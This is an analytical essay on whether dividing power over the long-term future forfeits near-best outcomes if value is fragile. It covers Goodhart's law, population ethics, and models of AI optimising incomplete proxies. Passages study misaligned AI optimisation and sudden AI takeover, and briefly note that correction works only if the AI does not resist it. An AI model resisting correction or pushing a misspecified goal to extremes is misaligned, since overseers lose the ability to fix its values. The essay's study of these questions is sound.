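# Does dividing power over the long-term future forfeit the best outcomes if value is fragile?

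## The argument and the scale it uses

Philosophers who write about the long-term future ask what could become of humanity, and of whatever comes after it, over thousands or even billions of years. One of their questions is who will control that future. Power might stay spread across many people, states and cultures that want different things, or it might end up with one government, group or machine. The usual argument for spreading power is that concentrated power is unfair and its mistakes are hard to correct.

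One argument against dividing power assumes that only a few of the futures open to humanity come anywhere near the best, and that the rest, including pleasant ones, fall far short. If so, people who share power but pursue different goals may never reach one of those few. Sharing power would then make the future safer and fairer, but humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved.

### The argument in steps

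A *powerholder* is a person or group with significant influence over the long-term future. Under *pluralistic control*, many powerholders with different values share that influence, and none of them can overrule all the others. Under *unified control*, one person, group, institution or AI system can make every major decision according to one set of values. A *near-best future* is, roughly, one at least 90% as good as the best that humanity could realistically reach.

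1. Only a narrow range of possible futures is near-best.
2. Humanity will reach so narrow a range only by precise steering.
3. Only unified control can steer that precisely.
4. Some controller who could actually come to power might do so.
5. So pluralistic control gives up the upside, meaning the chance of a near-best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define a "narrow" target by imagining that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. The target is narrow if, on that assumption, a future even half as good as the best is very unlikely (they suggest a chance below 1%). Because the definition assumes no extra effort, premise 1 leaves open how likely a great future is if people deliberately aim for one.

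The sequel to that essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), illustrates the point with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but flying machines are common because engineers aimed at flight. Wings are a more awkward case for the argument. They evolved more than once without anyone aiming at flight, so a blind process can sometimes hit a narrow target without the steering that premise 2 requires. Forethought doubts that the future will be like this, because hitting a narrow target by accident would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explained it. That seems a fair reason to grant premise 2 for now.

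Premise 3 looks easier to dispute. Many powerholders could steer precisely if they came to agree about what is good, and those who still disagreed might get most of what they want through *moral trade*, an exchange that parties with different moral views each regard as an improvement. The argument needs premise 4 because if no available controller could find the target either, dividing power would forfeit nothing.

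Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If careful reflection led nearly everyone to the same correct values, even a dictator might well reach a near-best future, and Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. But in that case a large and varied group would also reach one, so a dictator would be unnecessary. If reflection left people with very different values, the group would struggle, but so would anyone choosing a single controller, because most candidates would have the wrong values. The argument is strongest between these cases, when people disagree enough to keep a group from reaching a near-best future but a particular candidate still has a decent chance of having the right values.

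### Measuring the value of a future

The *best feasible future* is the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. Moorhouse and MacAskill place it at the 99.99th percentile of possible futures, ranked by value and weighted by probability, so there is only a one in 10,000 chance that the future goes better. A *near-best future*, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

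This benchmark depends on how likely different futures are, as well as on which are possible. If a controller with exactly the right aims had less than one chance in 10,000 of taking charge, the future it would create could lie above the 99.99th percentile, and a less good future would set the benchmark. So premise 4 requires such a controller to be more than barely possible.

Percentages of value mean little until someone says how to measure value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do it with gambles. Extinction gets the value 0, where extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future gets the value 1. Now take any future F that lies between them, and find the probability p at which a gamble, with chance p of the best feasible future and chance 1 − p of extinction, is exactly as good as having F for certain. That probability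 is the value of F:

v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction, such as those that contain little except suffering, get negative numbers. A future is worth −1 if a 50–50 gamble between it and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

The method comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory that usually concerns one person's preferences. Here it concerns a ranking of prospects by how good they are, impartially considered. The ranking has to satisfy four conditions:

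- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- *Continuity*: for any future between extinction and the best feasible one, some value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as that future.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with some third prospect otherwise, is better than the same chance of B with that third prospect otherwise.

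Any ranking that satisfies all four fits a numerical scale, and fixing the two end points fixes every other number on it.

Not every moral view satisfies them. The numerical form of the argument does not apply to someone who thinks that certain pairs of futures are incomparable, or that there is no such thing as impartial goodness. People who reject consequentialism (the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends wholly on its results) can still use the scale, because ranking a gamble highly does not commit them to taking it. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a person may hope for the gamble, as the better prospect, and still think it very wrong to run such a risk on other people's behalf.

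A wonderful future can score low on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them very happy and free to live almost as they like. War is gone, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. In an illustrative table, they give this future a value of 0.8 on some moral views and 0.0001 on another, because the views differ on how much better the best feasible future would be. A future worth 0.01 could likewise consist entirely of good lives, since the scale measures a share of what humanity could have had.

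The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 have no special significance on this scale either. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, or from 0.90 to 1. This matters for step 5, because its conclusion would hold whether pluralistic control reliably led to a future worth 0.85 or to one worth 0.01. Both outcomes forfeit every near-best future, but compared with the best feasible future, the first loses only 0.15 and the second loses an alarming 0.99. The argument therefore has to show that value falls steeply outside the narrow range if it is to be worrying. For this, its defenders rely on *value fragility*, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly different values is worth very little by one's own values.

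MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding extinction and comparable catastrophes this century above 80%, and the average value of the future in that case below 0.1. With round figures of 0.8 and 0.1, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Raising every surviving future to the level of the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. These estimates are personal judgements, and according to Forethought, MacAskill once put the value of the future given survival below 0.01, later came close to 0.1, and then settled between 0.05 and 0.1. They also cover surviving futures of every kind, so we can't infer from them whether one controller or many would be better placed to achieve the larger gain.

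### What the upside is worth

Step 5 identifies something that pluralistic control gives up, but it makes no recommendation and leaves open whether the loss matters. As an invented example, suppose pluralistic control guarantees a future worth 0.05, while unified control offers a 10% chance of the best feasible future, worth 1, and a 90% chance of a future worth 0. The expected value of unified control is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, twice what pluralistic control guarantees.

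A *risk-averse evaluator* ranks a gamble below a certain outcome equal to the gamble's expected value. Such an evaluator would prefer a sure 0.1 to this gamble, but whether they would also prefer a sure 0.05 depends on their *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed value they rank equal to the gamble. If it is 0.07, they still prefer unified control. If it is 0.03, they prefer pluralistic control and give up the possible upside. So the argument also needs a claim about how much of that upside a risk-averse evaluator should be willing to give up. The scale makes such a claim harder to supply, because it already defines a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, as exactly as good as a sure 0.1.

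### Unified control without a dictator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a concept of unified control that is broader than tyranny, the *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

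Singletons and unified control overlap, but a singleton can exist without unified control. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic": it may contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may decide its aims. A world republic would be a singleton with pluralistic control if shifting coalitions bargained over every major decision and no party could overrule all the rest. If one party with a settled creed could decide everything, control would be unified even if the republic held elections. Premise 3 concerns this second case, because hitting a narrow target requires all decisions to serve one set of values, even when a single government makes them.

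Most of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton don't depend on near-best futures being rare. A single top-level agency could end arms races, prevent a scramble for space that burns up the resources in dispute, and stop evolutionary pressure from pushing civilisation toward a terrible outcome. But he also warns that a bad singleton would have no other states to limit the damage. When one state among many ruins itself, its rivals may overtake it, its people can emigrate, and better ideas can arrive from abroad.

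The number of powerholders can also be anywhere from one to the whole population. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* treats this number as something to optimise, and examines how much diversity of values among powerholders gives the best chance of a near-best future.

### Who has argued for the parts

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Each writer discussed here supports or explores part of it, but none defends the whole.

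Premise 1 owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. Yudkowsky was contrasting human values with the goals a machine might have, and he did not say that one human's values would be ruinous by another's standards.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why the reasoning should stop there. People differ from one another too, and if small differences matter enormously under extreme optimisation, most people might be hopeless at steering the future by each other's standards. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) comes closest to stating the logic of the whole argument when he writes that the more exactly right the direction has to be, "the tighter, it seems, we must grip the wheel". Followed to the end, this logic leaves only one's own heart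 fit to be dictator, and only as it is at this very moment, since a book or a love affair might change it. He presents this as where certain abstract assumptions lead, notes how unappealing it is, and says that it is not Yudkowsky's view. His own answer turns to the balance of power, because he thinks goodness needs only enough strength to protect itself, which is much less than a dictatorship. Nate Soares, of the same institute as Yudkowsky, also refuses the last step. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he wants to hand the question to a sound decision process and says he has no wish to build the future that he personally would like.

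Moorhouse and MacAskill make a long case for premise 1 but draw nearly the opposite practical lesson. MacAskill wants society to aim first for what he calls *viatopia*, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. The Forethought essay considers a close relative of the numbered argument, which says that if the target is narrow and other people will never come to share your values, you should seek as much power as you can. The essay rejects this as the main lesson, partly because one person's gains would be so small. Someone who holds a billionth of all power and multiplies it a hundredfold would still, on the essay's figures, secure only about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. If values do tend to converge, ordinary efforts to improve the future can achieve more than that. This is persuasive as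 advice to one ambitious person, but it has less bearing on a society choosing between institutions that divide power and institutions that unify it, because that choice concerns all of the power rather than a tiny share.

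## Why slightly wrong aims might lose almost all value

Yudkowsky based his case for value fragility on a few thought experiments in *Value is Fragile*. In one, a mind cares about nearly everything humans care about but lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that those feelings ought to be about something real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third mind makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

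Each of these minds lacks just one human value, and Yudkowsky thinks each would produce a future worth almost nothing. He thinks losing any one of several values would be this bad, though not that losing any value at all would be. He doesn't object to a strange future. He expects a bad future to be dull, and a good one to include a galactic civilisation full of beings whose pleasures we couldn't begin to understand.

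Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently clever mind need not come to dislike repetition, because the human taste for novelty is an accident of evolution. He expects most agents that maximise something to explore only while exploring is useful, and then to repeat the best option they have found. That is a decent reason to expect repetition from a mind without boredom, but it doesn't show that repetition destroys nearly all value. For that claim, Yudkowsky mostly relies on the reader's reaction to the examples, and he says that the full defence is spread across his other posts.

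### A more exact claim

Value fragility is the claim that when two value systems, A and B, differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for A will by default be worth very little according to B.

The words "by default" allow for exceptions. Let A be "make as many paperclips as possible" and B be "make at least one paperclip". A future optimised for A satisfies B completely, though a future with only one paperclip is nearly worthless by A's standard. People who care mainly about preventing suffering also have less to fear from other people's goals, because a universe of paperclips or bare rock contains no suffering. And if A gives some weight to B, a future optimised for A may also be quite good by B's standard.

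Carlsmith separates value fragility from a claim about reflection. Suppose that two people start with slightly different desires and moral convictions, and that each works out which values they would endorse after thinking as well as possible. The reflection claim is that they would still end up with somewhat different values. Neither claim entails the other:

- *Fragility without lasting disagreement.* Everyone reflects their way to the same values from a wide range of starting points. Had anyone ended up with slightly different values, that person's ideal future would have been worthless to the rest, but nobody does.
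- *Lasting disagreement without fragility.* People never agree, however long they reflect, but each of them rates everyone else's ideal future at 0.95.

Both claims are needed to conclude that you should expect almost no value from a future your neighbour has optimised for his considered values.

### How agreement breaks down at the extremes

The usual explanation for fragility comes from *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height predicts skill imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. This is *regressional* Goodhart, which is fairly easy to correct because a selector can allow for the imperfect correlation in advance. *Extremal* Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It happens when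 the selector optimizes for the measure so strongly that the options fall outside the range where the correlation held.

Yudkowsky's mind without boredom fits this pattern. Compare a controller who wants only enjoyment with someone who wants both enjoyment and variety:

1. Among the lives people actually lead, the two would give similar rankings, because repetition dulls enjoyment.
2. A very powerful controller can choose from a far larger set of options, including minds redesigned so that enjoyment never fades.
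3. In that larger set, nothing ties enjoyment to variety any longer.
4. The option with the most enjoyment may therefore be a single experience on a loop, with no variety at all.

Carlsmith gives the general form of the argument. Once the correlation between slightly wrong values and the right ones has broken down, you can't infer anything about a future's worth by the right values from the fact that it is the best possible by the wrong ones. Its expected value is then about that of a random possible future. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth roughly nothing, so the expected value is roughly nothing too.

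He adds that this argument isn't airtight, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The gap seems to me to be that the argument as stated doesn't allow for partial failure.

The looping future, for instance, still contains an enormous amount of enjoyment, so it is hardly a random arrangement of matter. Its value to someone who also wants variety depends on how they combine enjoyment and variety. Much of the value may remain if they add the two, but none does if they multiply them.

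El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether pushing harder on a measure helps or hurts depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Roughly, if huge errors are very rare, an option with an outstanding score probably owes much of it to real merit. If they are common enough, most top-scoring options are badly overrated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case and formalises the law without assuming independence.

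To apply any of this to the long-term future, we would need to know how discrepancies between two moral views are distributed across possible futures, which general theorems can't show. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes the related criticism that the literature on Goodhart's law has not directly addressed which models would be informative about extinction-level cases.

### What happens to an omitted good

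In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a simple kind of wrong aim, one that leaves something out. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot, which stands for any powerful agent, maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in goal that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a minimum value.

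Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute omitted from its proxy ends up at the minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources on something in the proxy. They point out that this final state need not be bad.

Their main theorem applies to every proxy that omits at least one attribute the human values. For any level of value, however low, optimising such a proxy eventually brings the human down to that level or below, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can guarantee this. It is enough that the benefit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows,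 that benefits and resource use both add up across attributes, and that the resources needed for a further unit of any attribute never fall below some positive minimum.

A small invented example meets these conditions. Let x be prosperity and y be freedom, with negative numbers for oppression. The budget is x + y = 10, and the value of the result is

V = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

so each extra unit of either good adds half as much as the one before. The controller wants only prosperity and starts with none.

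| Prosperity (x) | Freedom (y) | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | −2 | −2.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30.00 |

Each row is better than the last by the controller's standard, but by the full standard, the first five units of prosperity are a great improvement, the next five cancel it, and any beyond that are disastrous.

The size of the loss depends on how low freedom can fall. If it cannot fall below 0, the controller stops at a value of 1.00, which is about half the best possible. If it can fall to −5, the controller stops at −30. So the theorem establishes enormous losses only where the omitted thing can become enormously bad. That may be true of suffering and oppression, but it probably isn't true of beauty if the worst possible outcome is having none.

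The loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is surprisingly mild. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, eventually below where it started. The same happens if they choose any other pair.

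The best mix has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only two of them reaches about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best. A system that omits only one attribute reaches 87%. If 0 in this example stands for extinction, 87% is just short of near-best and far from worthless.

### How close is close enough?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists weaknesses she sees in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. As Carlsmith reports, she objects that Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value are rather specific kinds of "slightly different", since each deletes a whole component of human value. You could argue in the same way that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But systems that learn to draw faces from examples don't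 usually leave out the nose. Their errors are smaller and more spread out, and Grace expects the same of errors in learned values.

Yudkowsky has at times made the more general claim, which Carlsmith quotes, that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI created from it would fall off rapidly. If that is right, many kinds of small error in the specification would greatly reduce the value, not just a few badly chosen deletions.

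Some mathematics helps here. Suppose that for every possible future, the controller's valuation v′ differs from yours, v, by at most ε. Let b be the best available future by your values, and let c be the one the controller picks. Then

v(c) ≥ v′(c) − ε ≥ v′(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because the valuations differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because the controller rates c at least as highly as b. If b is worth 1 and ε is 0.05, then c is worth at least 0.9, so it is near-best. This is true however intensely the controller optimises.

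So value is not fragile if "slightly different" means rating every future almost the same. That condition is hard to meet, because it covers futures that nobody has yet imagined. A single future that the controller rates at 1 and you rate at 0 may be enough to lose everything, if the controller picks it. Two value systems can disagree this much about a future even when their descriptions are nearly identical. For example, omitting boredom from a description of human values changes only one line, but it moves the looping future from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

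The comparison with faces doesn't settle whether slightly wrong aims would lose almost all value. A system that generates faces produces typical ones, close to the examples it learned from. If you instead search for the image that a face-recognition network scores highest, you tend to get patterned noise that no human would call a face. How well the comparison applies depends on whether the future's controller behaves more like the generator or the search. People are also much better at judging faces than whole worlds, so they may not notice where a learned set of values has gone wrong.

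Grace also suspects that a future shaped by imperfect values might still seem to us a wondrous utopia, though not the best one we could have devised. If so, that answers Yudkowsky's fear of a dull and pointless universe. It does less to answer the argument about pluralistic control, because such a utopia may still be far less valuable than the best feasible future.

### Milder optimisation and later correction

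Extremal Goodhart requires extreme optimisation, and Carlsmith has asked whether fragility does too. In the paperclip example it apparently doesn't, because even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips creates little that humans value, and a half-hearted effort to help humans creates few paperclips. But human values and paperclips are far more than slightly different, and he worries that constant use of the example biases the discussion. He suggests considering instead an AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before its behaviour became unrecognisable. Similarly, if two people both want to increase welfare, but one equates it with pleasure and the other with getting what one wants, moderate efforts by either would often please both.

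Real agents may never optimise that hard. Many don't maximise any single quantity, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences. An agent might care mostly about the near future, or it might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the available resources. If it needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%, it has much less reason to seize them.

A small body of research concerns ways to build systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the limit. One proposal, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from a top fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the very best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another, in which the robot must leave unchanged every attribute that its proxy goal omits. In their model, any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values its own attributes correctly. They concede that this is hard in practice, because the robot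 would have to protect a presumably long list of things that nobody has written down.

One objection is that a controller confident in its values has little reason to hold back, because a less optimised future is worse by its own standard. Uncertainty about those values would give it a reason, but if near-best futures are rare, a restrained controller will probably miss them even with exactly the right values. Restraint limits the damage from wrong aims by giving up some of the precise steering that was supposed to justify unified control.

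Correcting an AI's values over time may be more promising. Grace notes that the case for fragility seems to assume that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If people can keep adjusting the AI, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. She treats this as an empirical question and says she has seen little analysis of it.

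Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what correction could achieve in principle if the human can replace the proxy at regular intervals and the robot wastes no resources. If the human always chooses the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, each step improves the outcome, as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. This can continue until the most important attributes matter equally. If the robot also leaves attributes omitted from the proxy unchanged at each step, and the human has it trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable, the world converges on the best possible state, even if every proxy is incomplete.

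These results need the same condition that guarantees ruin under a fixed proxy, plus some extra assumptions about the shape of the value and cost functions. In the model, an incomplete aim therefore ruins the human when nobody revises it. The model also assumes that the human knows what is valuable well enough to choose the next proxy, and that the robot doesn't resist the change. Either assumption may fail in practice. Under unified control, nobody outside could force such a change, and a controller with slightly wrong values would have to recognise the error by standards it doesn't fully share.

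## Which moral views make near-best futures rare

Humanity could also fall far short of the best feasible future without anyone optimising for the wrong goal. In the common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are happy and free, and almost everyone gets what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this utopia could contain a moral flaw that destroys most of its value, and that the people living there might never notice. They therefore reject *easygoing liberalism*, the view that abundance and individual freedom are enough for a mostly-great future because it doesn't much matter which lives people choose.

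### What could be wrong with a common-sense utopia

The utopia's most obvious flaw is that it fits inside one solar system, when a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable. But a larger population wouldn't make the existing inhabitants better off, so they have no particular reason to want one.

A civilisation could also use plenty of resources but divide them wrongly among lives. On the *total view* in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, each life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive critical level, so a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same resources can support either 100 lives with a wellbeing of 2 or 10 lives with a wellbeing of 15. On the total view, the larger population is better, by 200 to 150. With a critical level of 3,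 the larger population scores −100 and the smaller one 120, so the best choice on one view may be worse on the other than extinction, which scores 0.

Digital beings, minds that run on computers, may one day far outnumber biological people. The utopia as described rules out much suffering among them, but their lives could still be far worse than they might have been, for example if people owned them like any other software. Owning them might be wrong in itself, even if they enjoyed their work. If switching one off counts as a death, an enormous number could die. Giving digital beings full rights, including votes, isn't clearly safe either. Their numbers could grow so fast that they soon controlled society, and someone who thinks human values are distinctively important might then regard almost everything worthwhile as lost.

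People could also be wrong about wellbeing. According to hedonism, it consists of good and bad experiences. Objective-list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theories equate wellbeing with getting what you want. Today the three have similar practical implications, because money, health and education usually help by all of them. As with Goodhart's law, they may diverge when there are many more options. A civilisation that can design minds could fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might consider that future close to ideal, while an objective-list theorist might consider it almost worthless.

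Moorhouse and MacAskill name many more possible errors, and they stress that there is often no safe choice. Some environmentalists, for example, would want most of the universe left as a nature reserve, which on other views would waste nearly everything. They also point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs, and that often even the victims didn't see anything wrong. This history is good evidence that whole societies can miss grave moral errors, but weaker evidence that a single error can eliminate most of a future's value, because a very unjust society may still contain a great deal of good.

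### Value as a product of factors

One error could do that much damage if the components of value multiply instead of adding up. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill score each future from 0 to 1 on each of N factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. All scores are equally likely, and the scores on different factors are independent. A future's value is the product of its scores. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

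Each score averages 1/2, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. With five factors, the mean value is therefore

(1/2)^5 ≈ 0.03

Three-quarters of futures in this model are worth less than 0.034. The best feasible future, represented here by the 99.9th percentile, is worth about 0.48.

To find how many futures are mostly-great, let L = −ln x. The share of futures worth at least x is then

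1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24)

About 1.5% of futures reach 0.24, which is half of 0.48. That is slightly above the 1% limit for a narrow target. But the essay officially places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. Only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that, 0.32, which is below the limit.

So the model supports premise 1 only weakly. The share of mostly-great futures rises to 1.5% with four factors and 16% with two, and falls to 0.08% with ten. It is hard to know how many factors to count, since someone could reasonably treat happiness and autonomy as two factors or as parts of one.

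The other assumptions matter even more. The table shows how changing one assumption of the five-factor model affects the share of mostly-great futures, with the benchmark kept at the 99.99th percentile.

| Assumption | Mostly-great futures |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% |
| All five scores always equal | 13% |
| Value is the average of the scores | 62% |
| Every score lies between 0.8 and 1 | 95% |
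| One score runs from −1 to 1 | 0.4% |

The factors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same institutions and habits of thought would affect many of them. A society that reasons well about digital minds, for example, will probably reason well about population too. But even if the scores always move together, 87% of futures miss the target.

Whether the factors multiply matters much more. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This suggests that a serious problem in one area reduces the value of success elsewhere, but not that it cuts the value of the whole life to 3% of the best, as it could if the factors multiplied. The right way to combine the factors may be somewhere between multiplying and averaging them, and the share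 of mostly-great futures differs greatly between those two methods.

The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill omitted negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. The product model can't allow negative scores on every factor, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. The last row of the table avoids this by letting only one factor go below zero. Near-best futures then become only a little rarer, but the average value of the future falls to exactly 0. The omission therefore does little harm to premise 1, but it matters much more for the conclusion that a larger or more powerful civilisation would be better on average.

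### Linear views and the best use of resources

A moral view can be fussy without having five separate ingredients. Moorhouse and MacAskill classify views by whether value has an upper limit, what the limit applies to, and how good and bad things combine:

| Kind of view | What a mostly-great future requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Most accessible resources, in nearly the best use | Fussy |
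| Bounded over the whole universe | Almost the same as a linear view | Fussy |
| Bounded over humanity's contribution, goods and bads counted separately | Almost no bads | Fussy |
| Bounded over humanity's contribution, goods and bads counted jointly | Goods that comfortably outweigh bads | Easygoing |

On a *linear view*, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources well used. Total utilitarianism, which values the sum of wellbeing, is the standard example. Each region of space and time makes its own contribution, whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose a civilisation uses a share s of all accessible resources, and that its average use is a fraction e as valuable as the best possible use. If the best feasible future comes close to perfection on both counts, this civilisation's future is worth about

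v = s × e

A mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.5, so neither factor can be below 0.5. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

Even a civilisation that reached every galaxy would need a high e. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would have one by default, because they think value per unit of resources is *fat-tailed*, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to make up much of the total, as with personal wealth or citations of scientific papers. If so, a few possible uses of matter and energy are far better than nearly all the rest. On a linear view, the ideal future would then copy the best arrangement as often as possible, whatever its size.

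Some of the evidence comes from reports of extreme experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described a few seconds of bliss before his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

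MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the two writers were exaggerating. The survey is also limited because it measured intensity, whereas a civilisation would need to know how much value it gets for its resources. An ecstatic hour and a dull one probably use about the same energy in a human brain, so the comparison is some evidence about value per unit of energy, but only for human minds.

They add that if you are unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, your expected distribution is fat-tailed anyway. This seems like less convincing support for premise 1. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that many likely uses of resources are nearly as good as the best, and a 10% chance that almost none are. The small chance can dominate your estimate of how much value is at stake, but you should still expect near-best uses to be common. A better argument is that matter can be arranged in astronomically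 many ways, most of them worth nothing. This argument also needs some care, because future people won't choose among those arrangements at random. They will choose things they like, and some of those may also be valuable.

On a *superlinear* view, value grows faster than resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside as very implausible, partly because these views would justify accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. In a footnote, they consider utilitarians who care most about the chance of creating infinite value. These utilitarians would try the most promising method first, so additional resources might matter less and less to them. They would still count few futures as near-best, because the future would have to serve a very unusual purpose.

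### Views with an upper limit

Linear views can favor a tiny chance of a near-best future over a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which many people find absurd. The utopia occupies one of about 10^22 reachable star systems, so it is worth about 10^−22 at most, even if it uses its resources perfectly. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.000009, or nearly 10^17 times as much. Philosophers call this preference for tiny chances of enormous value *fanaticism*. A *bounded view*, on which value can't exceed some upper limit, can avoid it.

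If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's future may change the total only slightly, because the universe may be vastly larger than the part we can observe and probably contains many other civilisations. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually levels off is almost a straight line, so filling twice as many galaxies would add almost exactly twice as much value. The view would then be as fussy in practice as a linear one.

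An easygoing view therefore needs a limit on humanity's own contribution, and the limit has to be low enough for humanity to get near it. The result then depends on how goods and bads combine. Let one unit be the amount of good in a common-sense utopia, and use the invented function

f(x) = x/(1 + x)

which gives one utopia half of the maximum value of 1. Let g be the amount of good and b the amount of bad, weighted so that one unit of bad cancels one unit of good. Counting them *separately* gives f(g) − f(b), and counting them *jointly* gives f(g − b).

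A future with 5 units of good and no bad is worth f(5) = 0.83 by both methods. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad is worth more by the joint method, at f(9) = 0.90, but less by the separate method, at 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41.

The separate method becomes extremely demanding in a large civilisation. If humanity fills 10^22 star systems and one part in 10^22 goes to bad things, the bads fill the equivalent of one star system. The goods are worth almost exactly 1, but the bads subtract 0.5, so the civilisation falls just short of being mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to today's world economy spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. The standard is higher still if bads matter more than goods or can subtract without limit.

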